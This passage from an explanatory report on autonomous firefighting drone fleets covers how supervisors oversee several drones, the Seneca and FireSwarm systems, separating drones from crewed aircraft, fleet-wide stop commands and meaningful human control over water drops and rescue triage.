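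Much of the theory comes from other fields. Researchers who study automation in general have long described how people lose track of a process once a machine runs it, and then struggle to take over when the machine fails. Research on startle and surprise comes largely from aviation. These effects probably apply to drone supervisors too, but a fire service can't use their size in a cockpit to estimate how often a supervisor would approve a bad drop.

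In the invented example of a sensor network, a scout drone wrongly confirmed 91 false alarms a year. A supervisor who rejected 90% of them would still approve about nine drops a year in places with no fire. If the same supervisor got used to tapping "approve" and rejected only 40%, that number would rise to about 55. A service could check for this habit by slipping known false alarms into training exercises and counting how many the supervisor approves.

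### Alerts by exception

If the software alerts the supervisor only when something needs attention, the supervisor doesn't have to watch every drone. The NASA experiment is good evidence that this helps, since the number of pilots who dealt with the battery fault rose from two to ten. However, the assistant combined alerts with recommendations, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from each.

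A supervisor who sees only alerts can't notice what the software has dismissed, such as a picture of an injured walker it failed to recognise. Someone should therefore also look at a sample of the dismissed pictures.

The form of an alert matters too. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that touch signals, alone or with visual ones, improved awareness compared with visual signals alone, without adding to workload. But the study measured awareness with the same kind of self-rating that failed to show any difference in the NASA study. A stronger test would count the hazards people noticed.

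### Explaining why a drone changed its plan

A research group at the University of Notre Dame has worked with emergency services on the human-on-the-loop design behind DroneResponse, the river-search system described earlier. Its work identified four ways in which a display can mislead someone who supervises several drones:

- The display gives more information than the person can process.
- The person forms a wrong picture of what is happening.
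- Badly chosen colours and alarms draw attention to the wrong thing.
- The person fixates on one piece of information and misses another.

Firefighters said that after finding a victim, they would want to give the victim all their attention, which would leave nobody watching the other drones.

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tried to help supervisors by having each drone report why it had changed its behaviour. A drone that flew into mist, for example, would report that it was flying lower and slower to see better. Twenty-six students reviewed recordings of simulated missions, including one in which a drone mistook a ball for a person and began tracking it. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students couldn't understand or check them all.

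The researchers then shortened the explanations and put the relevant video frames beside them, so a supervisor could check the drone's reasoning in one place. They showed a full explanation only when the software's confidence was below a set level. Otherwise, a coloured border indicated that the drone was acting by itself.

The video frames are a clear improvement because they give the supervisor evidence to judge. The confidence rule is riskier, because if the software mistakes a ball for a person with high confidence, the supervisor sees only a coloured border. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also recommend giving priority to explanations of behaviour that could jeopardise the mission, which seems a better rule for emergencies. A planned water drop should come with a full explanation however confident the software is.

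The FleetScape team later drew on the group's work with responders when designing its display. *Firefighters’ Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024), a study based on a field trial, cites the same work on the need for distinct visual cues and explanations of drones' decisions. Similarly, several of the NASA pilots wanted the assistant's reasons for a recommendation to appear automatically, although they could already ask for them.

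### Shifting autonomy with workload

Another remedy is for software to take over more decisions when the supervisor is busy and hand them back when the workload falls. Hunt and colleagues cite a proposal to do this by measuring activity in the supervisor's brain with near-infrared light. The Wing study estimated workload from wearable sensors, but the researchers processed the data after the sessions. Software that adjusts to the supervisor's workload would need a reliable estimate within seconds.

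The supervisor is also likely to be busiest when crews, helicopters and drones converge on the fire, which is when a wrong decision could hurt someone. Software that stopped requiring approval then would remove the check when it was most needed. It would be safer for the software to take over routine work, such as assigning search sectors, and for a person to keep approving drops however long the queue gets. Drones waiting for approval could hold their water, or the incident commander could send some of them home.

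Workload stays raised after a small reduction in fleet size, so a supervisor whose fleet has just shrunk by two drones may not be ready for a new task. Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could use a larger change in fleet size to "shock" the operator out of this state. That is hard to recommend at a real fire when the evidence comes from seven-second clips, particularly since large increases also reduced accuracy.

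### Gestures and voice commands

Faster commands would shorten each intervention and so raise fan-out. *A ROS2 Based Human-in-the-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (Pandey, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets a rescuer steer a drone by pointing left or right. The software combines an ordinary camera with depth sensing and responds in under 50 milliseconds. Without retraining, it recognised the gestures of real people in a public set of videos with 80% accuracy. In simulated fog with ten metres of visibility, accuracy was 77% with depth information and 24% without.

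At 80% accuracy, the software misreads one gesture in five. A rescuer can repeat a gesture if the drone turns the wrong way in an open field, but not if it flies into a wall. Training on real people raised the modified image model's accuracy to 99%, though gestures may be harder to recognize through smoke or in bulky protective clothing than in the videos.

Gestures are more useful to a firefighter directing one nearby drone than to a supervisor with ten. The drone has to see the person making the gesture, and if several drones could see the same firefighter, they would need a way to tell which one it was for. The team's tests measured how well the software recognised gestures, not whether people could manage more drones with it. Voice commands can name a drone and work at a distance, but Pandey and colleagues note that they are unreliable in noisy places, and engines, pumps and radio traffic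 make a fireground noisy.

A single command for a whole group can save much more time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* points out that the effort of commanding robots one by one grows in proportion to their number, while one command shared among many takes much less time per robot. "All drones hold outside the valley" takes as long to say for ten drones as for two. A group command doesn't help when the supervisor has ten different pictures that each need a decision.

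### Splitting the supervisor's job

A second person can take half of the drones or half of the tasks. In the queue example, six drones would overwhelm one supervisor, but two supervisors with three drones each would answer requests in 40 seconds on average. If both could answer requests from any of the six, the average would fall to about 27 seconds, because neither would sit idle while the other had a queue. But each would have to keep track of all six drones, and they could give the same drone conflicting orders.

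Dividing the tasks looks more promising for emergencies. The Oregon State pilots had trouble avoiding other aircraft while supervising their own, and the Wing pilots spent more time looking at the air traffic display than at their drones. One person could handle traffic and the radio while another looked at what the drones had found, so the second person could concentrate on a victim without leaving the airspace unwatched. None of these experiments compared one supervisor with two, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

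The service would have to decide which of the two supervisors can order a drone to leave, to preserve unity of command. It would also have to staff both positions whenever the fleet can launch itself. If only one supervisor is on duty, the software should launch fewer drones.

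## Dropping suppressant, avoiding crewed aircraft and stopping the fleet

A second supervisor gives someone time to check a water drop, but the check only helps if the drones wait for it before dropping. Seneca, a Californian company, makes foam-dropping drones that had worked only on prescribed burns by November 2026. It is a useful case because two fire services have ordered its system and the company has explained much of how a mission runs.

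### A mission with five drones

The mission starts when a camera, a lookout sensor or a 911 caller reports a fire. Firefighters then send a GPS position to the drones through an app, mark areas to avoid, and launch the drones from a towed platform, according to TechSpot. This isn't self-dispatch, but the software takes over much of the work after the launch:

1. The drones fly to the position at about 30 miles an hour (13 metres a second), a few dozen feet above the ground. Firefighters don't steer them. A volunteer who trained on them told Aspen Public Radio's *Aspen Fire to launch state-of-the-art fire drones as early as next year* (2026) that a drone stops if something is in its way.
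2. On arrival, they use artificial intelligence to locate the exact spot of the fire, as Denver7's *Aspen to become first city in the country to use wildland firefighting* reports.
3. Each drone hovers, measures its distance from the fire and the wind speed, and sets the angle and speed of its jet.
4. The drones attack one after another and fly back to the platform, where one technician refills them and changes their batteries.
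5. Once firefighters reach the fire, they decide whether it needs another run.

The firefighter therefore chooses a place, and the software chooses which heat source to target there. If the caller's position is off by 100 metres, the hottest thing nearby could be a campfire or a parked truck. A fire service could reduce this risk by limiting how far from the given position the drones may search and requiring human approval before they go farther.

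The last step leaves a gap before the crew arrives. Aspen's fire chief, Jake Andersen, wants the drones for mountain fires that can take his crews an hour or two to reach. A drone at the edge of its range takes about 20 minutes to fly out and back, so it could make two runs in the first hour, before any firefighter had seen the result. Someone would have to judge from the drone's camera whether to send it again.

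None of these accounts describes a separate approval just before release. At a training session in Aspen, the volunteer flew one drone a few hundred feet and released the water himself. This shows that a person can control the drop, but not whether the automated sequence waits for a person's approval.

### Sixty gallons of water

Each drone carries about 100 pounds of water (12 US gallons), so five drones carry about 60 gallons (227 litres). The much larger numbers in the announcements are for foam, which is mostly air. Seneca (2026) gives about 500 gallons of finished foam per sortie, and KJZZ gives 500 to 1,000. The 60 gallons of water would have to expand about eightfold to make 500 gallons of foam and about seventeenfold to make 1,000. CBS News' *Colorado community prepares for wildfires with new firefighting drones* reports that 12 gallons of water become 60 gallons of foam. At that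 fivefold expansion, five drones would deliver 300 gallons of foam.

Foam clings to vegetation and slows runoff, so a gallon of water can do more good as foam, but it can't absorb much more heat than plain water. Heating 60 gallons of water to boiling point and evaporating all of it takes about 590 megajoules, roughly the heat from burning 33 kilograms of dry wood. This comparison only indicates the scale, because a drop can put out a fire without absorbing all of its heat, and some of the water always misses.

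Seneca's founder, Stuart Landesberg, told Denver7 that the load provides about as much suppression as a full wildland engine. A Type 6 engine, a common kind built on a large pickup chassis, carries at least 150 gallons of water and can turn it into foam too, so it is fairer to compare the drones' 60 gallons with the engine's 150. The drones' advantage is that they might arrive an hour earlier.

### What Aspen and San Bernardino County have ordered

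The Aspen Fire Protection District was Seneca's first customer. Its board accepted a private donation for the drones on condition that contract talks succeeded, according to the district's *Board of Directors Regular Meeting Minutes* (2026) for January. Seneca announced the five-year deal in February and promised delivery that summer. In June the district was still writing its operating manuals and waiting for FAA approvals. The FAA granted a waiver in late October, and the district hopes to use the drones on real fires in 2027.

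Aspen Public Radio reports a cost of about $500,000 a year for five years, or roughly $2.5 million, all from donors. The January and February minutes give no price, and the Aspen Fire Protection District had not yet signed the contract in February. Seneca's announcement gives the price only as "multi-million dollar". None of these documents confirms the $5 million figure that has also appeared in reports. The lower figure is better to use until someone publishes the contract, because it comes from the buyer.

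The waiver makes Aspen's preferred use difficult. The drones may fly up to 200 feet in Pitkin County but not over populated areas, and someone must keep them in sight at all times. To send one over a ridge, the department needs a person on top of the ridge or on the far side. If a lightning strike is an hour's climb away, an observer has to make that climb before the drone can fly there.

San Bernardino County, California, ordered five drones in October 2026 for delivery in the first half of 2027. Ryan reports in *California Fire Department Orders Autonomous Firefighting Drones* (AVweb, 2026) that one pilot will be able to supervise several of them. The announcement didn't specify which FAA permissions this would need or how the drones would coordinate with crewed aircraft.

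The county's fire chief, Dan Munsey, wants to stop 90% of fires before they exceed 10 square feet, a circle just over a metre across. Seneca claims a response time of five to ten minutes from detection. Even a fire detected at ignition would stay that small only if its edge advanced no faster than about 11 centimetres a minute during a five-minute response, or 5 centimetres a minute during a ten-minute one. Fire might spread that slowly through smouldering leaves, but it spreads far faster through dry grass in a breeze. The target seems out of reach for most fires unless the drones are already very close.

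Experienced firefighters disagree about how useful the drones will be. Charles Werner, a former fire chief who founded an association for emergency drone users, is optimistic about the company but doubts its current aircraft are big enough. Joe Stutler, who has decades of experience as an incident commander, told KJZZ that he would try the drones but hadn't "seen any results". He has rarely seen even a 3,000-gallon water drop put anything out, so he would still send crews.

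Seneca and Aspen also hope to add bases that respond "within seconds of detection", a speed that suggests the drones would launch themselves.

### Where the water lands

A jet from a hovering drone is easier to aim than a drop from a moving aircraft, but wind still affects it. Water released 15 metres above the ground takes about 1.75 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance. If a gust of 3 metres a second carried light foam for the whole fall, the foam would land about 5 metres from its target, several times the width of a 10-square-foot fire. A dense jet would drift less, but drift is one reason for a drone to measure the wind and correct its aim during the release.

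After the same fall, the water hits the ground at about 17 metres a second. If a drone released its 45 kilograms over ten seconds, someone underneath would feel a steady push of up to 77 newtons, similar to holding up an 8-kilogram weight. A one-second release would push ten times as hard and could easily knock a person down a slope. Even the slower release could cover a firefighter's goggles or make a steep path slippery.

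Large drops of retardant can kill people on the ground. In August 2018 a Boeing 747 tanker released about 19,000 gallons over the Ranch Fire in California from an unexpectedly low height. The force brought down trees and branches, which killed Matthew Burchett, a battalion chief from Utah, and injured three other firefighters. Five Seneca drones together carry about 0.3% as much liquid, so a comparable blow is very unlikely. The greater danger from a small fleet is probably that a loaded drone falls on someone.

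American crews already have a procedure for drops from crewed aircraft. People on the ground move out of the way, and someone confirms by radio that the line is clear before the pilot releases the load. A drone needs an equivalent, which could combine several checks:

| Check before release | Who or what can make it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The heat source is the fire someone wants put out | A person comparing the drone's picture with the report | The report has the wrong position |
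| Nobody is underneath | The crew leader by radio, and a thermal camera | Trees hide a walker whom nobody knew about |
| No power line is in the jet's path | A map, and the drone's camera | The map is old, or smoke hides the wire |
| No aircraft is close by | The aerial supervisor, and the drone's own sensors | The aircraft isn't broadcasting its position |

The camera alone can't rule out people. In the earlier search example, even when the camera showed nobody, the chance that someone was there was still 7%, which is far too high for a heavy drop.

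Approval should also expire, because a crew may have walked onto a slope that was empty in the picture the officer approved two minutes earlier. The software could cancel the approval after 30 seconds, or sooner if it detects a person or the target moves. If five drones drop in turn, one approval could cover the whole series, provided that the officer can stop it between drops. But if steam and smoke from the first drop hide the area under the second, the officer should have to approve the next drop separately.

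### FireSwarm's larger loads

FireSwarm Solutions, the Canadian company that dropped out of the XPRIZE finals, uses fewer, larger aircraft. In 2025, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) described the company's plan to sling a collapsible water bucket under the Thunder Wasp, a Swedish turbine-powered quadcopter.

| | Seneca | FireSwarm |
|---|---|---|
| Load | About 100 pounds per drone | Up to 880 pounds per drone |
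| Speed | About 30 miles an hour | Up to 48 knots (55 miles an hour) |
| Endurance | Round trip of up to 10 miles | 60 to 90 minutes before refuelling |
| Refilling | A technician at the platform | The drone plans its own water pickups |

One Thunder Wasp could lift more than all five Seneca drones together. FireSwarm's founder, Alex Deslauriers, chose the Thunder Wasp because battery-powered drones carrying 50 to 100 pounds could fly for only 7 to 10 minutes. Seneca's longest round trip would take about 20 minutes at its average speed. Both claims could be true, because Deslauriers, a competitor, was describing older machines, and a Seneca drone flies home empty. Flight tests with full loads would show whether Seneca's drones can make that trip.

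FireSwarm's software plans its own water pickups, so it has to make another decision that affects people's safety. The nearest lake may have swimmers in it, or a helicopter may be filling its bucket there. The slung bucket also makes stopping harder, because a drone that has to land immediately must first set the bucket down or release it.

Uncrewed helicopters can carry much more. In April 2025 the software company Rain and the helicopter maker Sikorsky tested an autonomous Black Hawk in Southern California. It found and suppressed several brush fires while flying alongside crewed aircraft. Rain's chief executive said the helicopter dropped water in winds above 20 knots. The test is stronger evidence for coordination with crewed aircraft than anything Seneca or FireSwarm has published, but it was planned, and the developer reported the results.

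### The airspace over a fire

Pilots use the 12-mile Fire Traffic Area around an American wildfire to know where to call in. Closer to the flames, aircraft work in layers. The aerial supervisor typically circles at about 2,500 feet above the ground, air tankers wait at about 1,500 feet, and helicopters stay below 500. Tankers come down to a couple of hundred feet to drop.

TechSpot describes Seneca's drones as flying low enough to avoid interfering with air traffic. That is reasonable on the way to a fire, but helicopters descend to the same height to fill their buckets and may descend that low again to drop suppressant, so height won't reliably separate them from the drones over the fire.

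Drones and crewed aircraft can be kept apart by time and place. Drones could work at night, when crewed aircraft are often on the ground, or in the minutes before the first helicopter arrives, but they would need to leave early enough that the helicopter doesn't have to wait. Later, the aerial supervisor could give the drones one side of a ridge and keep the helicopters on the other. The drones' software would need to enforce that boundary as a hard limit.

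A drone can receive the position of any aircraft that broadcasts it through ADS-B, as long as no hill blocks the signal. Much low-level rural airspace in the United States doesn't require the equipment. To find other aircraft, a fleet has to use sensors, each of which has trouble near a fire:

- Radar works through smoke and in darkness, but hills block it, and a helicopter flying close to the ground can be hard to separate from the slope behind it.
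- Cameras can cover a wide area cheaply, but smoke and glare reduce their range.
- Microphones can pick up an aircraft from any direction, sometimes before it comes into view, but wind and the drone's own rotors can drown it out.

Combining two of these would help, as would placing some sensors on the ground, away from the rotors and smoke.

### Collisions and diversions

On 9 January 2025 a small drone hit a Canadian CL-415 aircraft that was fighting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, leaving a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the plane's wing. The crew landed safely, but the aircraft was out of service for several days during the fire. The drone's pilot, Peter Akemann, had launched it from a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire, flown it more than 2.5 kilometres and lost sight of it. He pleaded guilty to flying it unsafely.

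In September 2026 unauthorised drones caused firefighting aircraft to divert from the Timber Fire in California's Big Sur region. DroneLife's collection of news reports, *wildfire response*, says such incursions were rising sharply that year.

In these cases, people flew drones where they had no permission to, so the cases don't show how often an authorised fleet would get in the way. They still show how serious a mistake could be, since Akemann's drone weighed about 250 grams and one Seneca drone carries about 180 times as much in water alone.

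### Twenty seconds before a collision

A drone at 30 miles an hour and a helicopter at 100 knots (51 metres a second) approach each other head-on at about 65 metres a second. In 20 seconds they close:

(13.4 + 51.4) × 20 ≈ 1,300 metres

Suppose the drone's sensors detect the helicopter at that distance. If a supervisor needs ten seconds to notice the alert and find the right drone, and another five to choose a direction and send the command, five seconds remain for the manoeuvre. The drone can move at most 67 metres sideways in that time, minus whatever distance it loses in turning. If the drone's software reacts after one second instead, the drone has 19 seconds and could move about 250 metres.

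In the queue example from the previous section, a supervisor of five drones took two minutes on average to answer. For that answer to come in time, the helicopter would have to be almost 8 kilometres away when the alert appeared. The drones therefore can't wait for a person before avoiding an aircraft, and the supervisor should be on the loop for avoidance at most. People can still decide beforehand how the drones give way.

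The software should turn a drone away even when a collision is unlikely. If a collision would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary turn, turning away is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about 0.1%. The drones must also coordinate, because two that dodge the same helicopter could hit each other. The helicopter's pilot needs to know what they will do, and a drone that always moves towards a known holding area is easier to fly around than one that calculates a new path each time.

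### Pause, return, land or reassign

"Stop" can mean several different things for a drone in the air, and each is dangerous somewhere:

| Command | What the drone does | When it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hovers where it is | It is in a helicopter's path, or its battery is nearly empty |
| Return | Flies back to its base | Its route crosses other traffic, or it climbs to a preset height first |
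| Land | Comes down nearby | There are flames, people or a road below |
| Reassign | Leaves its task for another | The new task is also inside the area that people want clear |

Landing at once is often the safest default over an empty field, but it can be dangerous near a fire. If a drone lands in the flames, its battery could ignite and start another fire, and if it lands beside them, it could block a crew's escape route. A drone hovering above a crew should move sideways before it descends.

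Cutting the motors is a last resort. It may be right for a drone that is flying towards a helicopter and no longer responds to commands, if the ground below is clear. The motor cut-off button should be separate from the ordinary stop button so that nobody presses it by mistake.

### When one drone doesn't hear the command

A command to the whole fleet may reach only part of it. If each of five drones independently has a 95% chance of receiving a message, the chance that all five receive it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Sending the message three times would raise this to more than 99.9% if the losses were independent. But a drone behind a ridge will probably miss all three messages. Seneca's drones are more likely to be blocked this way because they fly low, so a stop command needs a second route, such as a satellite link or a relay through another drone.

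A stop command that reaches only some of the drones can also cause the others to take over the stopped drones' tasks. In the river search described earlier, a drone took over its partner's task after eight minutes of silence. Suppose the incident commander orders the fleet to stop because a crew has entered the drop area. Four drones receive the command and leave. The fifth, behind the ridge, misses the command and stops receiving reports from the other four, so it treats them as failed and flies in to finish their work.

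A commander could stop a drone from dropping water even if it never received the stop command, provided that each drop required a permission that expires. The control station could renew the permission every five seconds, and a drone that hadn't received a renewal for 15 seconds would lose the ability to release water. The commander could then stop the drops by ending the renewals. If each message had a 5% chance of being lost, a drone would wrongly lose its permission in about 3% of 20-minute flights, and the next renewal it received could restore it.

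The drawback is that a drone can't attack a fire where it has no link. A commander who knew that a remote valley was empty could give the drone longer-lasting permission for one target there. Nobody would be able to oversee the release itself, so this should be a deliberate choice.

Losing permission to drop doesn't tell the drone where to go. Its response to a lost link should depend on where it is:

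- On the way to the fire, it can hold briefly in case the link returns, then fly home by a route that the aerial supervisor already knows.
- Over the fire or a crew, it should leave first, by the shortest safe route, and wait outside.
- With too little battery to get home, it should go to a landing site that someone chose before the flight.
- With an aircraft nearby, it should keep clear of the aircraft before doing any of these things.

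Five drones that lose the link together also need different heights or departure times, or they may collide on the way back. Their routes should be predictable because managers suspend other flights when a drone goes missing. If managers know the drone will reach a certain clearing within six minutes, they may be able to reopen part of the airspace much sooner than if it could be anywhere.

### What a stop function needs

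A useful stop function for a fire fleet would have these properties:

- One action stops all drops, and the supervisor can also stop a single drone.
- Every drone confirms that it has received the command and, later, that it has obeyed.
- The screen shows at once which drones have not confirmed, with their last positions and expected routes.
- A stop overrides older tasks and any new plan the software makes, but not the avoidance of people and aircraft.
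- Anyone with a safety role at the fire can call for a stop, but only the person in charge of the fleet can restart it.
- The drones accept commands only from verified senders, so that an outsider can't stop or restart them.

The fourth property needs care because a drone that is turning away from a helicopter should finish the turn before it pauses. It should also report the delay, or the supervisor may assume that the command failed and issue a more harmful one.

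Testing should begin with difficult situations, such as sending the command while one drone is releasing water, another is behind a hill and a third is low on battery. A service could also block the main radio link, give the drones a false position, or have two supervisors send conflicting orders. Early tests should take place in simulation, followed by flights with plain water over empty ground. The simulation must be able to model the loss of every type of message, including the ones drones use to avoid each other.

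A few successful demonstrations are weak evidence that a fleet is reliable. If a fleet passes 30 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 10%. It takes around 300 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and tests in a single open field won't show how the fleet performs behind a ridge. Many of the tests may also need to be repeated for a new software version.

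The most useful measurement is the time from pressing the stop button until the last drone complies, because an average could conceal one slow drone. If the slowest drone takes 40 seconds, it can fly more than 500 metres in that time. Crews and helicopters would then have to stay at least that far from the drones' working area, or the commander would have to stop the fleet before the crews and helicopters set out.

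## Meaningful human control and responsibility for outcomes

A fleet that stops on command may still hurt someone before the command reaches it, and somebody then has to answer for the harm. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted people to stay responsible for the use of force, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of the control this required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes an account with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, and argues that it also suits civilian machines such as self-driving cars.

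### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. It has to get the relevant facts right and change its behaviour when those facts, or people's reasons, change. Testing this means asking what the system would do in other circumstances. A drone that drops water on an empty slope has done nothing wrong, but it fails the condition if it would also have dropped the water had a walker been there.

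Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It worked well until it was shown a husky in the snow, which it mistook for a wolf. A smoke detector trained mainly on forests could make a similar mistake over a caravan park.

The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility for what it does. That person needn't be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when the car crashes, but is responsible because they chose to drink earlier. Airline pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance computer in a split-second emergency, so part of their responsibility is to check beforehand that the cockpit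 will let them do what they should. A drone supervisor would have a similar duty at the start of a shift, and the manufacturer would have to make the check possible.

A person can press "approve" without providing either kind of control. An officer supervising ten drones might have nine seconds for each request. The screen shows the label "fire, 94%" and a small picture. The heat comes from a campfire with a family beside it, but the software has no category for a fire that people want, and the officer can't make out the family. The drop would go ahead whether or not the family was there, so it fails tracking. It also fails tracing if the officer, the chief who bought the system and the engineers who trained it were all unaware that the software confused campfires with wildfires. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* warns of the same problem wherever people supervise systems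 that act much faster than they can.

By contrast, Sendai's tsunami drones could meet the test for meaningful human control even though nobody approves the launch. They take off because people on the beach need to leave, and stay in their dock when there is no warning. If someone in the city government understands how the drones behave in high wind or after a cancelled warning, and accepts responsibility for using them, the launch traces back to that person.

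The theory of meaningful human control doesn't specify whose reasons a system must track. A drone fleet could go against its supervisor's wishes to follow a legislator's rule and still be under meaningful human control. A fleet under such control could also do wrong if people gave it bad goals.

*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) reports an argument that only tracing can settle who is responsible. If a walker is on the slope, the pilot, the chief and the programmer all have the same reason not to drop water, so the drone's response to the walker can't show which of them is responsible for it. This is a good objection to using tracking to assign blame, but a fire service still needs tracking to prevent harm.

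### Three designs

A service could require approval for every launch and drop, let the fleet follow preset rules while a person holds a veto, or leave it alone until crews arrive. The table considers who would fail whom in each case:

| What goes wrong | Approval of every launch and drop | Preset rules with a human veto | No intervention until crews arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet ignores a real victim | The manufacturer or service fails the victim if poor detection meant that nobody saw the picture | Whoever set the detection threshold too high fails the victim, as does a supervisor who saw the picture and wrongly dismissed it | The service fails the victim by having nobody check the pictures that the software rejected |
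| It sprays a person | The officer fails the person if the picture showed them and there was time to look. Otherwise, the service fails them both | The author of the rule fails the person if it required no check for people. The supervisor does if they could have stopped the drop | The chief who allowed unsupervised drops fails the person |
| It blocks a helicopter | The pilot fails the helicopter crew by launching without clearance. The designer does if the drone had to wait for approval to move away | The service fails the crew if its rules ignored other aircraft. A dispatcher does if they forgot to enter the helicopter | The service fails the crew by leaving nobody to answer the radio |

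Approval can satisfy both conditions if the officer has a clear picture, enough time and proper training. But requiring more approvals would not help a victim whose picture never reached the officer.

When drones follow preset rules, those rules must provide most of the tracking. The supervisor's veto is for facts the rules omit, such as a crew taking an unexpected path.

If no one intervenes after launch, people have to exercise all their control before it. That could be enough for a drone that broadcasts a warning, but the rules for a drop would have to account for everyone who might be on the slope. A chief who understood this and used the fleet anyway would be easy to identify afterwards, so the drop could meet the tracing condition even if it failed the tracking condition and the fleet was unsafe.

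### Experiments on handing decisions back

To compare such designs, researchers need a way to measure control. Verhagen and colleagues discussed this with five experts in an online focus group. All five thought that if an overloaded operator misses a decision they should have made, the system isn't under meaningful human control. The experts also warned that an outcome, good or bad, doesn't prove whether a person was in control, because a person in control can still make a mistake.

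In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) ran an experiment with 72 people recruited from their university and personal contacts. Each participant supervised a simulated robot in a burning building with 14 offices for up to 15 minutes, then repeated the task with another robot. The robots differed in how many decisions they made themselves, such as whether to send in a firefighter. Participants could take over any decision from the robot.

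Each robot estimated how morally sensitive a decision was, from 0 to 6, using formulas based on a survey and advice from Rotterdam's fire brigade. For sending a firefighter to a critically injured victim far from the source of the fire, when the temperature was above the safety threshold, the formula reduces to:

Moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building could collapse

With 30 minutes left, the result is 4.97. The less autonomous robot handed any decision above 3.5 to the participant, so the participant would decide whether to risk a firefighter's life. The more autonomous robot's limit was 5.0, so it would make this decision itself. In the survey, people became uncomfortable with software making the decision at about 4.2.

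| Result | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions passed to the person | 71% | 19% |
| Average score for meaningful human control | 51% | 47% |

Only 53% of participants noticed that the robots differed, despite the large gap in the top row. When the more autonomous robot kept a decision rated 4.2 or higher, participants took it back 27% of the time. Being able to take back a decision gives people little control if they rarely do it, so software should pass morally weighty decisions to a person by default instead of waiting for the person to claim them.

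Some of the decisions participants left with the robot may have been sensible, though, because it followed firefighting guidelines. The 4.2 figure measures public comfort and doesn't show who would have decided better. Participants generally rescued nearly all the victims with either robot, so the experiment can't show that handing decisions back saves lives.

Some participants saw only the robot's sensitivity estimate, some also saw which facts had produced it, and some saw the possible consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences took back more decisions, especially sensitive ones, but their overall control scores were not significantly higher. For a drone, an alert such as "the water may hit anyone on the path below" is likely to be more useful than a breakdown of the fire score.

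In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tested designs closer to the three above, though in a simulated hospital. Twenty-one people with no medical background played physicians in a pandemic who had to divide 16 patients between three intensive care beds, six ward beds and treatment at home. Everyone worked alone first, then with three kinds of software in random order: one gave advice, one took some of the patients, and one decided on all of them using the guidelines and the participant's stated values.

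Participants followed the ethical guidelines most often when they and the software shared the patients. The software deciding alone followed them no more often than unaided people did, yet participants reported about as much control in that round as in the others. Their sense of control was a poor guide to how much they actually had, as it was for the NASA pilots who overlooked a failing battery.

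Some participants deliberately broke the guidelines by sending a very sick but otherwise fit patient to the ward, to save an intensive care bed for someone who might arrive in a worse state. As a result, they followed the guidelines better across the whole group of patients. The software couldn't adapt to a change of plan like this. An incident commander might similarly keep the last loaded drone back from a small fire because the wind is about to turn towards a village.

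Software can also change how responsible people feel and how they assign blame. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) reports that people took less explicit responsibility for their decisions when they worked with either of two AI systems. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that the number of actions open to a human overseer affected how responsible participants considered the overseer and the system, but not the developer. The number of options on a supervisor's screen could therefore change how much people blame the supervisor and the machine, but not how much they blame the company that designed the screen.

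### How a detection score becomes an order of rescue

A fleet that finds several people has to list them in some order. The easiest is by the software's confidence, but that score estimates whether a person is there, and says nothing about how badly they need help. In this invented example, the last column multiplies the chance that the drone has found a person by the improvement in their chance of survival if rescuers go there first:

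| What the drone sees | Chance that it is a person | Improvement if rescuers go there first | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone waving in a field | 95% | 2 percentage points | 1.9 points |
| A faint, still shape under trees | 40% | 30 percentage points | 12 points |

A list sorted by confidence puts the waving person in the field first, although going to the trees first has about six times the expected benefit. A commander could still choose the field, for example because the trees are burning and the crew might not get out, but the screen should show how the list is sorted.

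Sensors also work less well on some people than on others. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) cites a test of software that estimated heart rates from drone video. Its overall error was 14.3 beats a minute, and it failed in a third of the recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected its performance. Much of the research on remote triage uses healthy volunteers or simulated injuries, so the results could be worse at a real disaster.

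One protocol that Longo describes, the Aerial Remote Triage System, ranks casualties by heavy bleeding, ability to walk, consciousness and signs of life. The drone gives spoken instructions but can't hear a reply. A casualty who is deaf or doesn't speak the language might not react and could end up in the wrong category. The designers added a "violet" category for cases in which it would be unethical to declare someone dead remotely.

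Poor detection can distort the search map as well. In the earlier example, a drone found 70% of the people it flew over, so one unsuccessful look lowered a cell from 20% to 7%. Under dense trees, it might find only 30%. The correct probability after one look would then be:

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

If the software used the 70% figure everywhere, it would put the wood at 7% and send the drones away too soon. Longo worries that being visible to the system could come to mean being eligible for rescue. A service can reduce this danger by measuring detection rates separately for woods, rubble and different groups of people, and by sending searchers on foot where drones often miss people.

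### Blame and the nearest operator

Longo wrote the review for STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops drone swarms for soldiers and emergency services. Longo argues that having a human in the loop is not enough for effective oversight. That person also needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. The officer who must decide in nine seconds from a small picture can change the outcome but doesn't have the relevant information.

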